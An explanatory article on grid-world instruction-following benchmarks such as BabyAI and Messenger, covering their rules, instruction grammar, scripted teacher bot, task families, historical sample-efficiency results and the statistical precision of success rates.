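# Grid-World and Embodied Instruction-Following Benchmarks: BabyAI, Messenger and Related Tests

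## What an instruction-following benchmark in a grid world is

A grid world is a simulated world made of square cells. A program called the agent controls a figure that stands on one cell among walls, doors and small objects. The agent takes one discrete action at a time, such as a turn or a step forward. An instruction-following benchmark puts the agent in such a world, gives it text to act on ("go to the red ball") and automatically checks whether it has done what the text calls for. Researchers repeat this over many tasks with newly generated layouts and report the share that the agent completed.

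BabyAI and Messenger are two common benchmarks of this kind. In BabyAI, the text is an instruction to find, fetch or move coloured objects. In Messenger, the text is a short game manual, and the agent must use it to work out which figure on the grid holds a message, which should receive it and which is an enemy. Researchers built both for agents that learn by practice, and now also use them to test large language models.

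### One step and one episode

The Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball*, a page in the documentation for Minigrid (the library BabyAI runs on), gives the rules for one of the simplest tasks. The agent starts in a single room with a red ball and some other objects as distractors. The instruction is always "go to the red ball".

At each step, the software passes the agent an observation. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) lists its three parts: an image of the cells in view, a number for the direction the agent is facing, and the text of the instruction. The agent then picks one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle or done. The last three have no use in the red-ball task. The simulator then works out the new state. By default, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Finally, the checking routine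 computes a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the next step begins.

One run through this loop, from the starting layout to the end, is an episode. The red-ball episode ends when the agent reaches the ball or runs out of steps. Failure earns 0, and success earns

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}.$$

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 earns a reward of 0.82, and one that arrives on the last step earns 0.10. The success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, counts both as one success (papers on Messenger call this the "win rate"). Agents with the same average reward can therefore have very different success rates. An average reward of 0.5 could belong to an agent that always arrives a little past the middle of the time limit, or to one that arrives almost at once in half of its episodes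 and never in the others.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues define the environment as a tuple $(X, A, O, T, R, \Omega, \gamma)$. $X$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. The function $T$ maps a state and an action to the next state, $R$ maps a state and an action to a reward, and $\Omega$ maps a state to what the agent sees of it. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

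### What the agent sees

If $\Omega$ returned the entire state, the red-ball task would be a matter of finding a short path on a map. Usually it returns much less, so the agent sees only part of the world at each step and must explore or remember the rest. This is called partial observability. In *optimal v0*, a set of recorded BabyAI episodes that Younis published, each image covers 7 by 7 cells. Minigrid encodes every cell as three numbers, for the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. A ball behind the agent is not in the image. An agent that always connects the words "red ball" to the right object may therefore still fail because it never turned round or forgot where it had already looked.

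In this literature, "embodied" means only that the agent has a position and a viewpoint, and that its actions change what it sees next. Turning left, for example, replaces the whole observation even though nothing in the room has moved, whereas a model's answer to one quiz question has no effect on the next. The body can be very simple. The Farama Foundation describes the one in Minigrid as a "triangle-like agent", while other benchmarks use a simulated robot in a furnished 3D room.

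The choice of body matters, at least for agents that learn from scratch. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built the same task ("go to the" plus a colour and an object) in Minigrid and in its sister library Miniworld, where the agent sees an 80 by 60 pixel colour picture from its own position in a 3D room. They trained a neural network on the flat version, copied parts of it into a network for the 3D version, and trained the new network for 200,000 steps. Copying only the part that estimates future reward improved learning by about 4% over a fresh start, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Copying only the part that chooses actions made learning about 9% worse, but this result is uncertain because the standard deviation was 14 points. Copying everything and freezing it, so that training could not change it, made learning 31% worse. Since the instructions and the goal were the same in both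 worlds, habits learned from one viewpoint seem to help little in another and sometimes hurt.

### The text: grounding, instructions and manuals

Grounding means connecting words to the objects, relations and events they refer to. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) give an example in the paper that introduced Messenger, *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent reads that a "mounted warrior is fleeing" and has to link the phrase to an arbitrary symbol that is moving away from it on the grid.

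How much grounding a task requires depends on how much the text varies. The red-ball task requires none, since an agent can ignore the sentence and do just as well. A Minigrid task with six colours and three kinds of object has 18 possible instructions, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that a programmer can replace each with a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in it. The agent then learns 18 separate signals rather than any English. At the other extreme, the Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments* lists a level whose instruction can be any sentence of BabyAI's artificial grammar. An agent on that level has to interpret the parts of the sentence, because it cannot see every combination in training.

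An input format can also make grounding easier by naming objects in words the agent can match to the instructions or manual. Hanjie and colleagues criticize RTFM, an earlier grid game with a manual, for this. Its grid contains the same words as its manual, and matching "goblin" to "goblin" is far easier than matching "aircraft" to an unexplained symbol. Text wrappers, which turn a game's state into sentences, have the same effect when they put the objects' names into the observation.

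Text in these tests can be an instruction, which states the goal, or a manual, which describes the world and leaves the agent to work out what to do. BabyAI is the standard example of the first and Messenger of the second. In Messenger, the goal is always to deliver the message and avoid the enemies, but the characters change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a platform game, where an instruction tells the player to go down the ladder and walk right immediately, while a manual explains that a key opens doors of its own colour.

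Their survey sorts the field slightly differently, by whether the agent needs the text. In "language-conditional" tasks the text is part of the problem, as with instructions, and in "language-assisted" tasks it only helps. Messenger is hard to place in this scheme. Its text is descriptive, like the survey's examples of assistance, but two games can look identical on the grid while the figures play different roles, so an agent without the manual can only guess. *Select-to-Act* (2026) repeats the survey's distinction but lists ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, as using language for auxiliary guidance, although ALFRED's text describes the task to be done. Sorting benchmarks by whether the text describes the goal or the world causes fewer such problems.

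There is a reason to care about both kinds. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled a speaker who knows which mushrooms are good and a listener who does not. The speaker may either name one mushroom to pick (an instruction) or give the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2 (a description). The listener then visits $H$ patches of three mushrooms each, and the speaker knows only what grows in the first. The worth of a remark is

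$$\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}},$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the listener's expected reward in the first patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ the average over all 84 patches that could turn up. With $H = 1$ the instruction wins, since the speaker can simply name the best mushroom in sight. As $H$ grows, the listener keeps arriving at patches where that mushroom is missing and has to pick at random, and the description pulls ahead. BabyAI's instructions are less narrow than the ones in this model, because "go to the red ball" names an end state and the agent must still find the moves. But they do expire with the episode.

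Hanjie and colleagues also object to using instructions as a test of language. They argue that when the text directly conveys the goal, an agent tends to learn a link between sentence and behaviour that suits the training tasks and little else, and in extreme cases it succeeds without proper grounding. That shortcut is harder to take with a manual, because a manual does not tell the agent which moves to make.

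### Learning the task, or meeting it cold

Researchers train agents for these worlds in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. It adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to maximise the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{k+1}$, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 50 steps away is multiplied by about 0.6. Learning is slow in grid worlds because the reward is sparse. It stays at zero until the agent completes the task, so an untrained agent has to succeed by chance before it learns anything. Luketina and colleagues write that such methods need millions or billions of interactions, and that the resulting agents often generalise poorly to tasks only slightly different from those in training.

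In imitation learning, the agent sees no rewards and learns by copying recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Younis published a typical collection of demonstrations, 1,000 episodes of a BabyAI task family played by an expert bot that its developers programmed to solve the tasks. This method requires that somebody already has a way to do the task. Researchers can also combine the two methods by training an agent to imitate first and then continuing its training by trial and error.

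Zero-shot testing means testing without training or worked examples on the task, but the amount of prior preparation varies. Hanjie and colleagues train an agent at length on some games, then test it on new games of the same kind. Researchers who test language models usually give the model the rules in its prompt and have it start playing.

### How a language model takes a step

A language model produces text, so software has to translate between it and the grid. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs language models on six games including BabyAI, describes a typical set-up. The first prompt contains the rules of the game, the goal of the episode and a list of permitted actions, each with a short explanation. In the BabyAI example, the goal is to open a yellow door. The prompt also gives two tips, one of which is that repeating an action makes no sense if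 the observation does not change. A text wrapper then describes the current observation in phrases such as "a blue box 3 steps right", and the model replies with the name of an action, such as "go forward". The software carries out the move, adds the new observation to the conversation and asks the model for its next action.

The model itself does not change during play. Its only memory of the episode is the history in the prompt, which Paglieri and colleagues cap at 16 observations, so a key the agent passed 20 steps ago may no longer be there. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, get a picture of the current state in addition to the text description, but the older history remains text only. If a model replies with an invalid action, the software points this out, makes a default move instead and logs the error.

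A score therefore measures a model together with its prompt, which is how Paglieri and colleagues define an agent. Small details of wording can matter. Their BabyAI prompt explains "pick up" as lifting the object below the agent, but in Minigrid the agent picks up objects next to it, so a model that took the explanation literally would waste steps.

### How exact a success rate is

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. If an agent completes each episode with probability $p$, independently of the others, the rate measured over $n$ episodes has a standard error of

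$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is the typical distance between the measured rate and $p$. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 25 episodes give a standard error of 10 percentage points. That is a realistic number of episodes. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes the benchmark's results, puts the number of runs at 5 to 25 per task, and with five BabyAI tasks this comes to between 25 and 125 episodes for each model.

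In 2024 results over 125 text-only BabyAI episodes per model, GPT-4o completed 77.6% and Llama 3.1 70B completed 73.2%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.776 \times 0.224 / 125} \approx 0.037$, or 3.7 points, for GPT-4o and 4.0 points for Llama. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 5.4 points, which is larger than the 4.4-point gap itself. These runs are too few to tell which model is better. Bringing the standard error down to half the gap would have taken roughly 760 episodes per model.

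The formula is unreliable for success rates near 100%. An agent that succeeds in all 25 test episodes gets a standard error of zero, but an agent that fails one time in ten would also succeed in all 25 in about 7% of such tests.

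## The BabyAI platform and how it was first used

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) asked how many examples an artificial agent needs before it can follow simple instructions. They ultimately wanted a person to be able to train an agent interactively, by telling it what to do and showing it how. They suspected that existing learning methods needed far more examples than anyone would have the patience to give. To find out, they built a simulated world that needed little enough computation to run for millions of episodes, a language whose instructions a program could check, and a tireless stand-in for the human teacher. The team, much of it at the Montreal research institute Mila, released all three as one platform.

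### Rooms, doors and keys

BabyAI's environment is MiniGrid, the forerunner of today's Minigrid library. Episodes take place in a single room of 6 by 6 cells or, more often, in a 3 by 3 grid of such rooms joined by doors. The rooms contain balls, boxes and keys, and every object and door is red, green, blue, purple, yellow or grey. The agent can carry one object at a time, and it must be carrying a key of the same colour to open a locked door. Objects also block the agent's way, so if a ball is in a doorway, the agent has to pick it up and drop it somewhere else.

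BabyAI uses the 7 by 7 view and seven actions described earlier, and the agent receives the view as a numerical code rather than a picture. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) tried small colour images instead. Training slowed from about 855 steps per second to 540, and on two of the six levels they tried, the agent learned nothing useful until they halved the learning rate. They kept the numerical code, reasoning that images would slow training without adding much realism, because neatly drawn tiles lack the shadows, hidden objects and changing viewpoints that make real vision hard.

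The step limit $n_{\max}$ in the reward for success, $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{\max}$, differs between tasks. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), which uses a version of BabyAI with text observations, allows 64 steps for "go to" and "pick up" tasks and 128 for the others. An agent that finishes in 12 steps therefore earns 0.83 on a "go to" task and 0.92 on a "put next to" task. Average rewards are comparable only between experiments with the same limits, which is one reason most BabyAI papers report success rates.

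### Baby Language

The instructions come from an artificial language, Baby Language, that is a small subset of English. It has four kinds of clause: "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put … next to". Each clause needs at least one description of a thing. A description consists of an article ("a" or "the"), an optional colour, a noun ("ball", "box", "key" or "door") and an optional location ("on your left", "on your right", "in front of you" or "behind you"). For each noun this gives 2 articles × 7 colour choices × 5 location choices, or 70 descriptions. The agent can open only doors and can pick up anything except doors, which fixes the number of clauses:

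| Clause | Possible descriptions | Number of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| go to … | any of the four nouns | 280 |
| pick up … | ball, box or key | 210 |
| open … | door | 70 |
| put … next to … | ball, box or key, then any noun | 210 × 280 = 58,800 |

The total is 59,360. Two clauses can be joined with "and", so there are $59{,}360 + 59{,}360^2 \approx 3.52 \times 10^9$ ways to write one part of a sentence. A sentence has either one part or two parts joined by "then" or "after you", which gives

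$$2 \times (3.52 \times 10^9)^2 \approx 2.48 \times 10^{19}$$

possible instructions. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues allowed at most one "then" or "after you" per sentence so that people could still read the result. The longest instructions therefore have four clauses.

The huge number of possible instructions somewhat overstates their variety. "Open the door, then go to the ball" and "go to the ball after you open the door" require the same behaviour, and swapping two clauses joined by "and" changes nothing either. Counting such equivalents once leaves about $3 \times 10^{18}$ different instructions. Nearly all of them combine "put" clauses, which make up 99% of the 59,360 clauses. The vocabulary is also tiny, but the language does test how an agent handles new combinations of familiar words.

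BabyAI's verifier checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction. For "go to a red door", it accepts any red door. The agent may complete clauses joined by "and" in either order, but "then" and "after you" require a specific order.

To follow the instruction "pick up the blue box", an agent may have to search four rooms, move a ball out of a doorway and find a yellow key, none of which the instruction mentions. The platform distinguishes between locked doors that the instruction names and locked doors that the agent discovers on the way. The Farama Foundation's *Synth*, for example, describes a level in which the agent has to unlock a door only if the instruction refers to it.

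### Nineteen levels and thirteen competencies

A BabyAI level is a distribution of missions, each consisting of an instruction and a starting layout. To build the 19 original levels, the team first listed 13 competencies, or separate skills an agent might need. For each level, they then chose a set of competencies and wrote a generator that produces only missions an agent with those competencies could solve.

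| Competency | What the agent must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Room | find its way around a single room |
| Distracting boxes | ignore grey boxes |
| Distractors | ignore boxes, keys and balls of any colour |
| Maze | travel through a 3 by 3 block of rooms |
| Unblock | move objects that are in the way |
| Unlock | find the key for a locked door that the instruction names |
| Implicit unlock | unlock a door that the instruction does not mention |
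| Go to, open, pick up, put (four competencies) | understand each kind of clause |
| Location | understand phrases such as "on your left" |
| Sequence | understand instructions with several clauses |

The easiest levels show how the team added one difficulty at a time. In GoToObj, the room contains only one object, so the agent can succeed without reading the instruction. In GoToRedBallGrey, the target is always a red ball surrounded by grey boxes. GoToRedBall, described earlier, replaces the boxes with objects of any colour. GoToLocal is the first of these levels in which the target varies among several objects, so the agent has to know what the words mean. BossLevel, at the other extreme, requires every competency. In an example from the Farama Foundation's *Boss Level*, the agent must put the grey ball next to a door, then open a red door and go to the ball on its left.

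Solving a BabyAI level can mean anything from walking up to the only object in a room to carrying out a four-part plan across nine rooms. The collection has also grown. According to EnvPool's *Minigrid*, the documentation of a program that runs many simulations in parallel, version 3.0.0 of the Minigrid library includes 96 BabyAI environments, most of them variants of the original levels with a different size or layout.

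The generators are meant to produce only solvable missions, but they sometimes produce impossible ones. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) reports a mission to open a green door in which the only green key lies behind that door. The benchmark drops the three levels that can produce such missions (Unlock, PutNext and GoToImpUnlock) and keeps the other 16. The fault was probably either rare when the platform was new or introduced in a later version of the code, because Hui and colleagues' agent succeeded in all 512 of its test missions on Unlock. If 1% of Unlock missions had been impossible, even a perfect agent would have had less than a 1% chance of solving all 512.

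### The scripted teacher

Collecting millions of human demonstrations was impractical, so the team wrote a bot to act as the teacher. On any level, the bot can demonstrate a whole mission or suggest the next action from any position. Because it is not meant to be a general learner, its programmers built in the knowledge of the tasks that a human teacher would have, such as how keys and doors work. The software also gives it each instruction already split into parts.

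The bot keeps a stack of goals and always works on the top one. Each goal is simple, such as going next to an object, picking something up, dropping it, opening a door or exploring. If the current goal requires something else first, the bot adds that as a new goal on top. Once it achieves the new goal, it removes it and returns to the one beneath.

If the instruction is "open the green door" and the door is locked, the bot puts "fetch the green key" on top of "open the green door". If it has not seen a green key, it adds "explore" and walks to the nearest cell it has not seen. If a box blocks the way, it adds the goal of moving the box. Once the key comes into view, "explore" is complete, and the bot walks to the key by the shortest path it can find, picks it up and returns to the door.

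The simulator stores the position of every object, but the bot does not use this information. It plans only from a record of the cells it has seen, so it has to search for the key just as the learner would. This restriction matters because the learner copies the bot. If the bot walked straight to a key three rooms away, a learner that sees only 7 by 7 cells could not tell why, and so could not learn the behaviour.

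### How many demonstrations an agent needed in 2018 and 2020

The historical results in this section come from small neural networks that learned each level starting with no knowledge of English or the world. Language models face a different problem because they start with knowledge of what words like "pick up" mean.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues counted a level as solved when an agent reached a success rate of at least 99%. They measured sample efficiency, the smallest number of demonstrations (in imitation learning) or episodes (in reinforcement learning) an agent needed to reach that rate.

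One part of the BabyAI agent processed the instruction word by word, and another processed the agent's view. The encoded instruction scaled and shifted the signals from the view, a technique called FiLM. This can make a network respond more strongly to red things when the instruction contains the word "red". The agent also needed a memory, which carried information from one step to the next, to keep track of rooms it had left.

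Even GoToLocal, with one room and one short sentence, took a great deal of teaching. Hui and colleagues later trained the 2018 agent and their own improved version on different numbers of demonstrations. The table gives the success rates, averaged over ten training runs:

| Demonstrations of GoToLocal | 2018 agent | 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 72.5% | 84.2% |
| 10,000 | 79.9% | 94.2% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
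| 100,000 | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 500,000 | 99.6% | 100% |

The 2018 agent needed between 100,000 and 500,000 demonstrations to exceed a 99% success rate. A tenfold increase in data raised its success rate from 72.5% to 95.3%, and another tenfold increase raised it to 99.6%. With reinforcement learning, the same agent needed even more, about 1.3 million episodes, to solve this level.

On GoTo, the version with nine rooms, the 2018 agent reached only 94.9% with 100,000 demonstrations. The bot averages about 57 moves per GoTo mission, so these demonstrations contain about 5.7 million moves. A person making one move per second would need 66 days of continuous play to provide them.

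The team tried two ways of reducing the number of demonstrations needed. One was a curriculum, in which the agent trains on easier levels before the target level. They tested five combinations of easier and harder levels. Pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations the agent then needed in the four combinations that included GoToLocal among the easier levels. Pretraining only on GoToObjMaze, where the agent must find a single object in a block of rooms, did not help. This surprised the team, since the harder level in that case also required searching through rooms. One possible reason is that an agent can solve GoToObjMaze without understanding the instruction, so it may learn to explore without learning what "red" or "key" refers to.

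They also tried interactive teaching, in which the teacher responds to the learner's mistakes. The agent started with about a thousand demonstrations. After each round of training, the bot demonstrated missions the agent had failed, enlarging the set by about a fifth, and a new agent trained from scratch on the larger set. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed, since the bot no longer demonstrated missions the agent could already do. But that number leaves out the many missions the agent had to attempt to find the ones it failed.

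Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that both methods would have to become at least a thousand times more sample-efficient before training with a real person in the loop became realistic. On GoTo, a thousandfold improvement would cut those 66 days to about an hour and a half, which a patient person could manage.

BossLevel was out of reach even with unlimited patience on the bot's side. After a million demonstrations, the 2018 agent completed 77% of its missions. Hui and colleagues raised this to 90.4% with the same number of demonstrations and three modest changes to the agent:

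- They removed an early step in the visual part (pooling) that merged information from neighbouring cells and so blurred where things were.
- They added shortcuts (residual connections) that let signals from the view pass around the FiLM layers unchanged.
- They changed how the network reads the three numbers for each cell. The 2018 agent took them as quantities, as if colour 4 were twice colour 2. The new one looks up each number in a table of learned vectors, so colours and objects become separate things with no built-in order.

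The gain of 13.4 percentage points on BossLevel is too large to be explained by chance in which test missions came up, since with 512 missions per agent the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. On GoToImpUnlock, where the agent must work out for itself that a door needs a key, the score fell from 87.2% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance. However, the team trained only one agent per level for these comparisons, so neither comparison accounts for random variation between training runs. The new agent solved 15 of the 19 levels by the 99% standard, up from 11. The four unsolved levels all involve instructions with several clauses, implicit unlocking or both.

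Hui and colleagues put the improvement in reinforcement learning at up to threefold. In imitation learning on GoToLocal it was nearer tenfold, judging by the table. These are substantial gains for such small changes, and they show how much the 2018 result depended on one particular network. The thousandfold estimate applied to the methods of its time, and other researchers could reduce it by redesigning the learner without changing the tasks.

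### A controlled test bed

The original software is no longer actively developed. Mila's *BabyAI*, the project's code repository, has carried a notice since 2023 that all its environments are now part of Minigrid. Researchers still use the levels, mostly because they can control exactly what an agent has seen.

The million demonstrations per level are still useful for studying how performance changes with the amount of training data. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026), a paper on robot control, trains on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of them and tests on 100 instructions per level. Other experiments make the test differ from training in a chosen way. This addresses a weakness of the original measure, which drew training and test missions from the same distribution. On a level with few possible instructions, an agent that scores 99% has shown it can handle new layouts, but not that it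 can handle new sentences.

*Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) has 200 training missions and two test sets of 150. One test set has new maps with the same mixture of tasks, and the other also has colour-object pairs and instruction sequences that never occur in training. An agent should cope with its first red key if it has learned "red" and "key" separately, but not if it has memorised whole phrases. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tests skills in a similar way. Its agent trains on four environments, where it learns to go to objects, pick them up, and open and unlock doors. The test environments combine these skills in new ways, for example by having the agent put one object next to another.

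Such comparisons work only if everyone uses the same environment, but simulators change over the years. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a library for sharing recorded episodes. Each dataset stores the settings of the environment that produced it, the random seeds and the software versions, so that others can rebuild the environment and generate the same episodes. A changed step limit, for instance, would make two scores incomparable, and nobody could detect the change from a list of moves alone.

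By November 2026 the collection included 170 BabyAI datasets of 1,000 bot episodes each. They cover every level in two versions, one with the usual partial view and one with the whole grid visible. A researcher can therefore train two agents on the same task and measure how much of the difficulty comes from not seeing everything. However, if the bot still plans only from cells it has seen, as the original did, an agent that copies it with the whole grid in view will learn to search for things it can already see. The datasets are also small by 2018 standards. Neither agent in the table above reached 99% on GoToLocal with 5,000 demonstrations, so 1,000 will not be enough to train a similar network to that level from scratch. The datasets are better suited to methods that begin with some prior knowledge or learn from many levels together.

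In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (January 2026) used BabyAI to ask whether an agent that learns words only by acting on them organises them as a language model does. They combined six verb phrases, including "go to", "move towards" and "escape from", with 18 colour-object pairs to make 108 instructions. They added "escape from", which is not part of Baby Language. They then trained ten networks to copy the bot on 10,000 demonstrations. The networks completed about 85% of the "go to" and "pick up" tasks and up to 95% of the "escape" tasks.

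A trained network turns each instruction into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats instructions with similar embeddings alike. For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi listed the $k$ instructions with the most similar embeddings in the agent, did the same for another model, and measured the share that appeared on both lists. With $k = 15$, the agent's overlap was between 0.66 and 0.70 with the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek and with BLIP, a model trained on images and text. It was 0.35 with the older language model BERT and 0.31 with CLIP, another image-and-text model. Random embeddings gave 0.13. The three large language models overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93.

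Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to a partly shared organisation of meaning. They also caution that the instructions are few and simple, and that similar geometry does not prove the same understanding. The figures for smaller $k$ suggest that the shared part is coarse. For Llama, the overlap was 0.04 at $k = 1$, 0.25 at $k = 5$, 0.47 at $k = 10$ and 0.70 at $k = 15$. These figures are close to $k/21$ (0.05, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.71), the overlap expected if two models agree on a group of about 21 related instructions but order them independently within the group. Every instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others, so an agent that had mostly learned to sort instructions by verb, and had little in common with Llama on how colours and objects relate, could produce similar figures.

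## How GoTo, PickUp, PutNext and multi-step tasks differ

Researchers group BabyAI's instructions by verb structure into task families such as GoTo, PickUp, Open and PutNext. Each family has its own success condition, which determines what the agent has to see, remember and plan.

One small layout shows most of the differences. The agent stands in a room at (1,1), meaning column 1, row 1, and faces east. A key lies at (4,1) and a ball at (4,4), three cells south of the key.

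### Going to an object

For "Go to the key", the agent moves forward twice, to (3,1), and the episode ends because the key is in the cell directly ahead. Facebook's research code repository *modeling long term future* includes an early copy of BabyAI's verifier, which first lists every object that matches the description. After each action, the verifier checks the cell in front of the agent and reports success if one of those objects is there. An agent next to the key but facing away from it has not yet succeeded.

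In a single room, GoTo tasks require little more than matching words to an object. The agent looks for the right colour and shape, turns round if it does not see them, and walks over. In the nine-room maze, the agent also has to remember which rooms it has already searched.

An agent can succeed at a one-room "go to" task without following the instruction, because facing the wrong object only wastes time. Suppose a room contains eight objects, each about five moves from the last. An agent that ignores the instruction would need about 40 moves to visit them all, well within the 64 that *Intelligent Go-Explore* allows, so its success rate would be 100%. It would find the target after about 22 moves on average and earn an average reward of 0.68, while an agent that walked straight there would earn 0.93. A high success rate on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless researchers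 also report how many steps the agent took.

### Picking an object up

"Pick up the key" takes three actions. The pick-up action works on the cell ahead, according to the prompt given to a vision-language model in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), so the agent must first do everything that "go to the key" requires. The early verifier then compares two consecutive states and reports success if the agent held nothing in the first and holds a matching object in the second.

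Because of this comparison, already holding the object is not enough. If the instruction is "open the red door, then pick up the red key" and the door is locked, the agent is already holding the key when it reaches the second clause, so it must put the key down and pick it up again. An agent carrying anything else must also put that down first, ideally where it does not block a doorway.

### Opening and unlocking doors

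To open a door, the agent faces it and uses the toggle action. The early verifier reports success if a matching door is directly ahead and open, even if it was already open when the agent arrived. Minigrid's current code runs the check only after a toggle, so an agent that finds the door open has to close it and open it again.

To open a locked door, the agent must first fetch the matching key, which the instruction doesn't mention. Searching for the key makes the scripted bot's demonstrations longer. Hui and colleagues report mean lengths of 31.5 moves for the Open level and 81.6 for Unlock, both in the nine-room maze.

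### Putting one object next to another

The early verifier checks for dropping an object but not for putting it next to another one. Minigrid's present verifier checks PutNext instructions whenever the agent drops something. The dropped object must match the first description and lie in the cell directly north, south, east or west of an object that matches the second. Moving the ball to the key does not satisfy "put the key next to the ball", because the agent must move the object named first.

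In the example layout, the shortest solution takes seven actions:

| Action | Agent's cell | Cell ahead | Instruction now complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. forward | (2,1) | (3,1) | |
| 2. forward | (3,1) | (4,1), the key | go to the key |
| 3. pick up | (3,1) | (4,1), now empty | pick up the key |
| 4. forward | (4,1) | (5,1) | |
| 5. turn right | (4,1) | (4,2) | |
| 6. forward | (4,2) | (4,3) | |
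| 7. drop | (4,2) | (4,3), the key | put the key next to the ball |

The first three actions depend only on the key. After that, the agent has to target an empty cell next to the ball rather than an object. The four candidates are (4,3), (3,4), (5,4) and (4,5), though walls or other objects can rule some of them out. The agent must then stand beside the chosen cell and face it, since drop also works on the cell ahead.

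Small mistakes in this last part add actions. After picking up the key, the agent could turn right, move forward once and drop the key on (3,3), for a total of six actions, but the episode would continue because (3,3) is diagonal to the ball. A more natural mistake is to treat the second half as "go to the ball". *Intelligent Go-Explore* describes the task as reaching the first object, picking it up, reaching the second and dropping the first next to it. An agent that "reaches" the ball in the GoTo sense stops at (4,3), facing south, with the ball directly ahead. It cannot drop the key in the ball's cell, and the cells to its left and right are diagonal to the ball. It has to turn right, step to (3,3), turn left and drop the key on (3,4), which brings the total to 11 actions.

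The instruction "pick up the key, then go to the ball" also takes seven actions in this layout, and the agent walks almost the same route. It ends one cell further on, at (4,3), still carrying the key. The two tasks need the same amount of walking, and PutNext is harder only because its goal is a relation between two objects.

PutNext also demands more perception and reading from the agent. In the example, the ball starts at the edge of the agent's 7 by 7 view, three cells to its right. If it were one row further south, the agent would have to find it later, while carrying the key. Six colours and three types of object give GoTo 18 possible targets, but they give PutNext 18 × 17 = 306 ways to put one object next to a different one. The Farama Foundation's *Put Next* describes the task as designed to have a very large number of possible instructions. Trial and error would also be too slow,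 because eight objects form 56 ordered pairs, and at around 12 moves a pair, trying them all would take about 670 steps. *Intelligent Go-Explore* allows only 128.

The Farama Foundation warns that the scripted teacher bot cannot solve the three variants with "Carrying" in their names, so imitation learning on these variants would need another source of demonstrations.

### Location phrases

A phrase such as "behind you" is relative to the agent's position and direction at the start of the episode. For a single instruction, the early verifier divides the grid along two lines through the agent's starting cell. One line separates "in front of you" from "behind you", and the other separates left from right.

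The regions are large and overlap. In the example, the ball is both "in front of you" and "on your right", although it is three cells to the side. The key is only "in front of you", because it lies on the line between left and right.

The phrase also goes out of date as soon as the agent moves. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the ball on your right". The agent moves forward twice, turns right, and ends up at (3,1) facing south. The ball is now on its left, but the instruction still refers to that ball. If the room has a second ball, the agent has to remember which way it was facing at the start, or work it out from its moves.

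*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives independent evidence that this takes memory. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. On GoToLocal, this network did not need memory, since a single view shows whether the agent is facing the right object. It needed its own memory on PickupLoc, which uses location phrases, and on PutNextLocal.

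### Walking, words and relations

The families differ in how far the agent has to walk and in how much it has to work out, and a success rate mixes the two. The bot's demonstrations help to separate them. These are the mean numbers of moves that Hui and colleagues report:

| Task | One room | Nine rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 5.0 (GoToLocal) | 56.8 (GoTo) |
| Pick up | 6.1 (PickupLoc) | 57.8 (Pickup) |
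| Put next | 12.4 (PutNextLocal) | 89.9 (PutNext) |

Increasing the layout from one room to nine adds about 52 moves to "go to" and "pick up" missions and 78 to "put next" missions, for which the agent may have to find two objects in different rooms. In both layouts, "pick up" takes about one more move than "go to" because of the pick-up action itself. Mission lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation for GoTo of 46.7 moves, almost as large as the mean.

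Younis's newer recordings give fairly similar figures. They average 52 moves per episode in GoTo (52,366 moves in 1,000 episodes) and 30 in Open. Chance could explain the difference between the Open average and the older 31.5. The GoTo average is about three standard errors below the older one, so the bot or the layouts may have changed slightly.

Walking cannot explain how hard the one-room levels are to learn. The table shows how many thousands of demonstrations or reinforcement-learning episodes agents needed to reach a 99% success rate. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated the number of demonstrations by fitting a smooth curve to the 2018 agent's results, and the ranges reflect their uncertainty about where the curve crosses 99%. The episode counts are means and standard deviations over ten training runs by Hui and colleagues.

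| Level | Demonstrations, 2018 agent | Episodes, 2018 agent | Episodes, 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 148–193 | 1,311 ± 251 | 611 ± 760 |
| PickupLoc | 204–241 | 1,797 ± 290 | 982 ± 266 |
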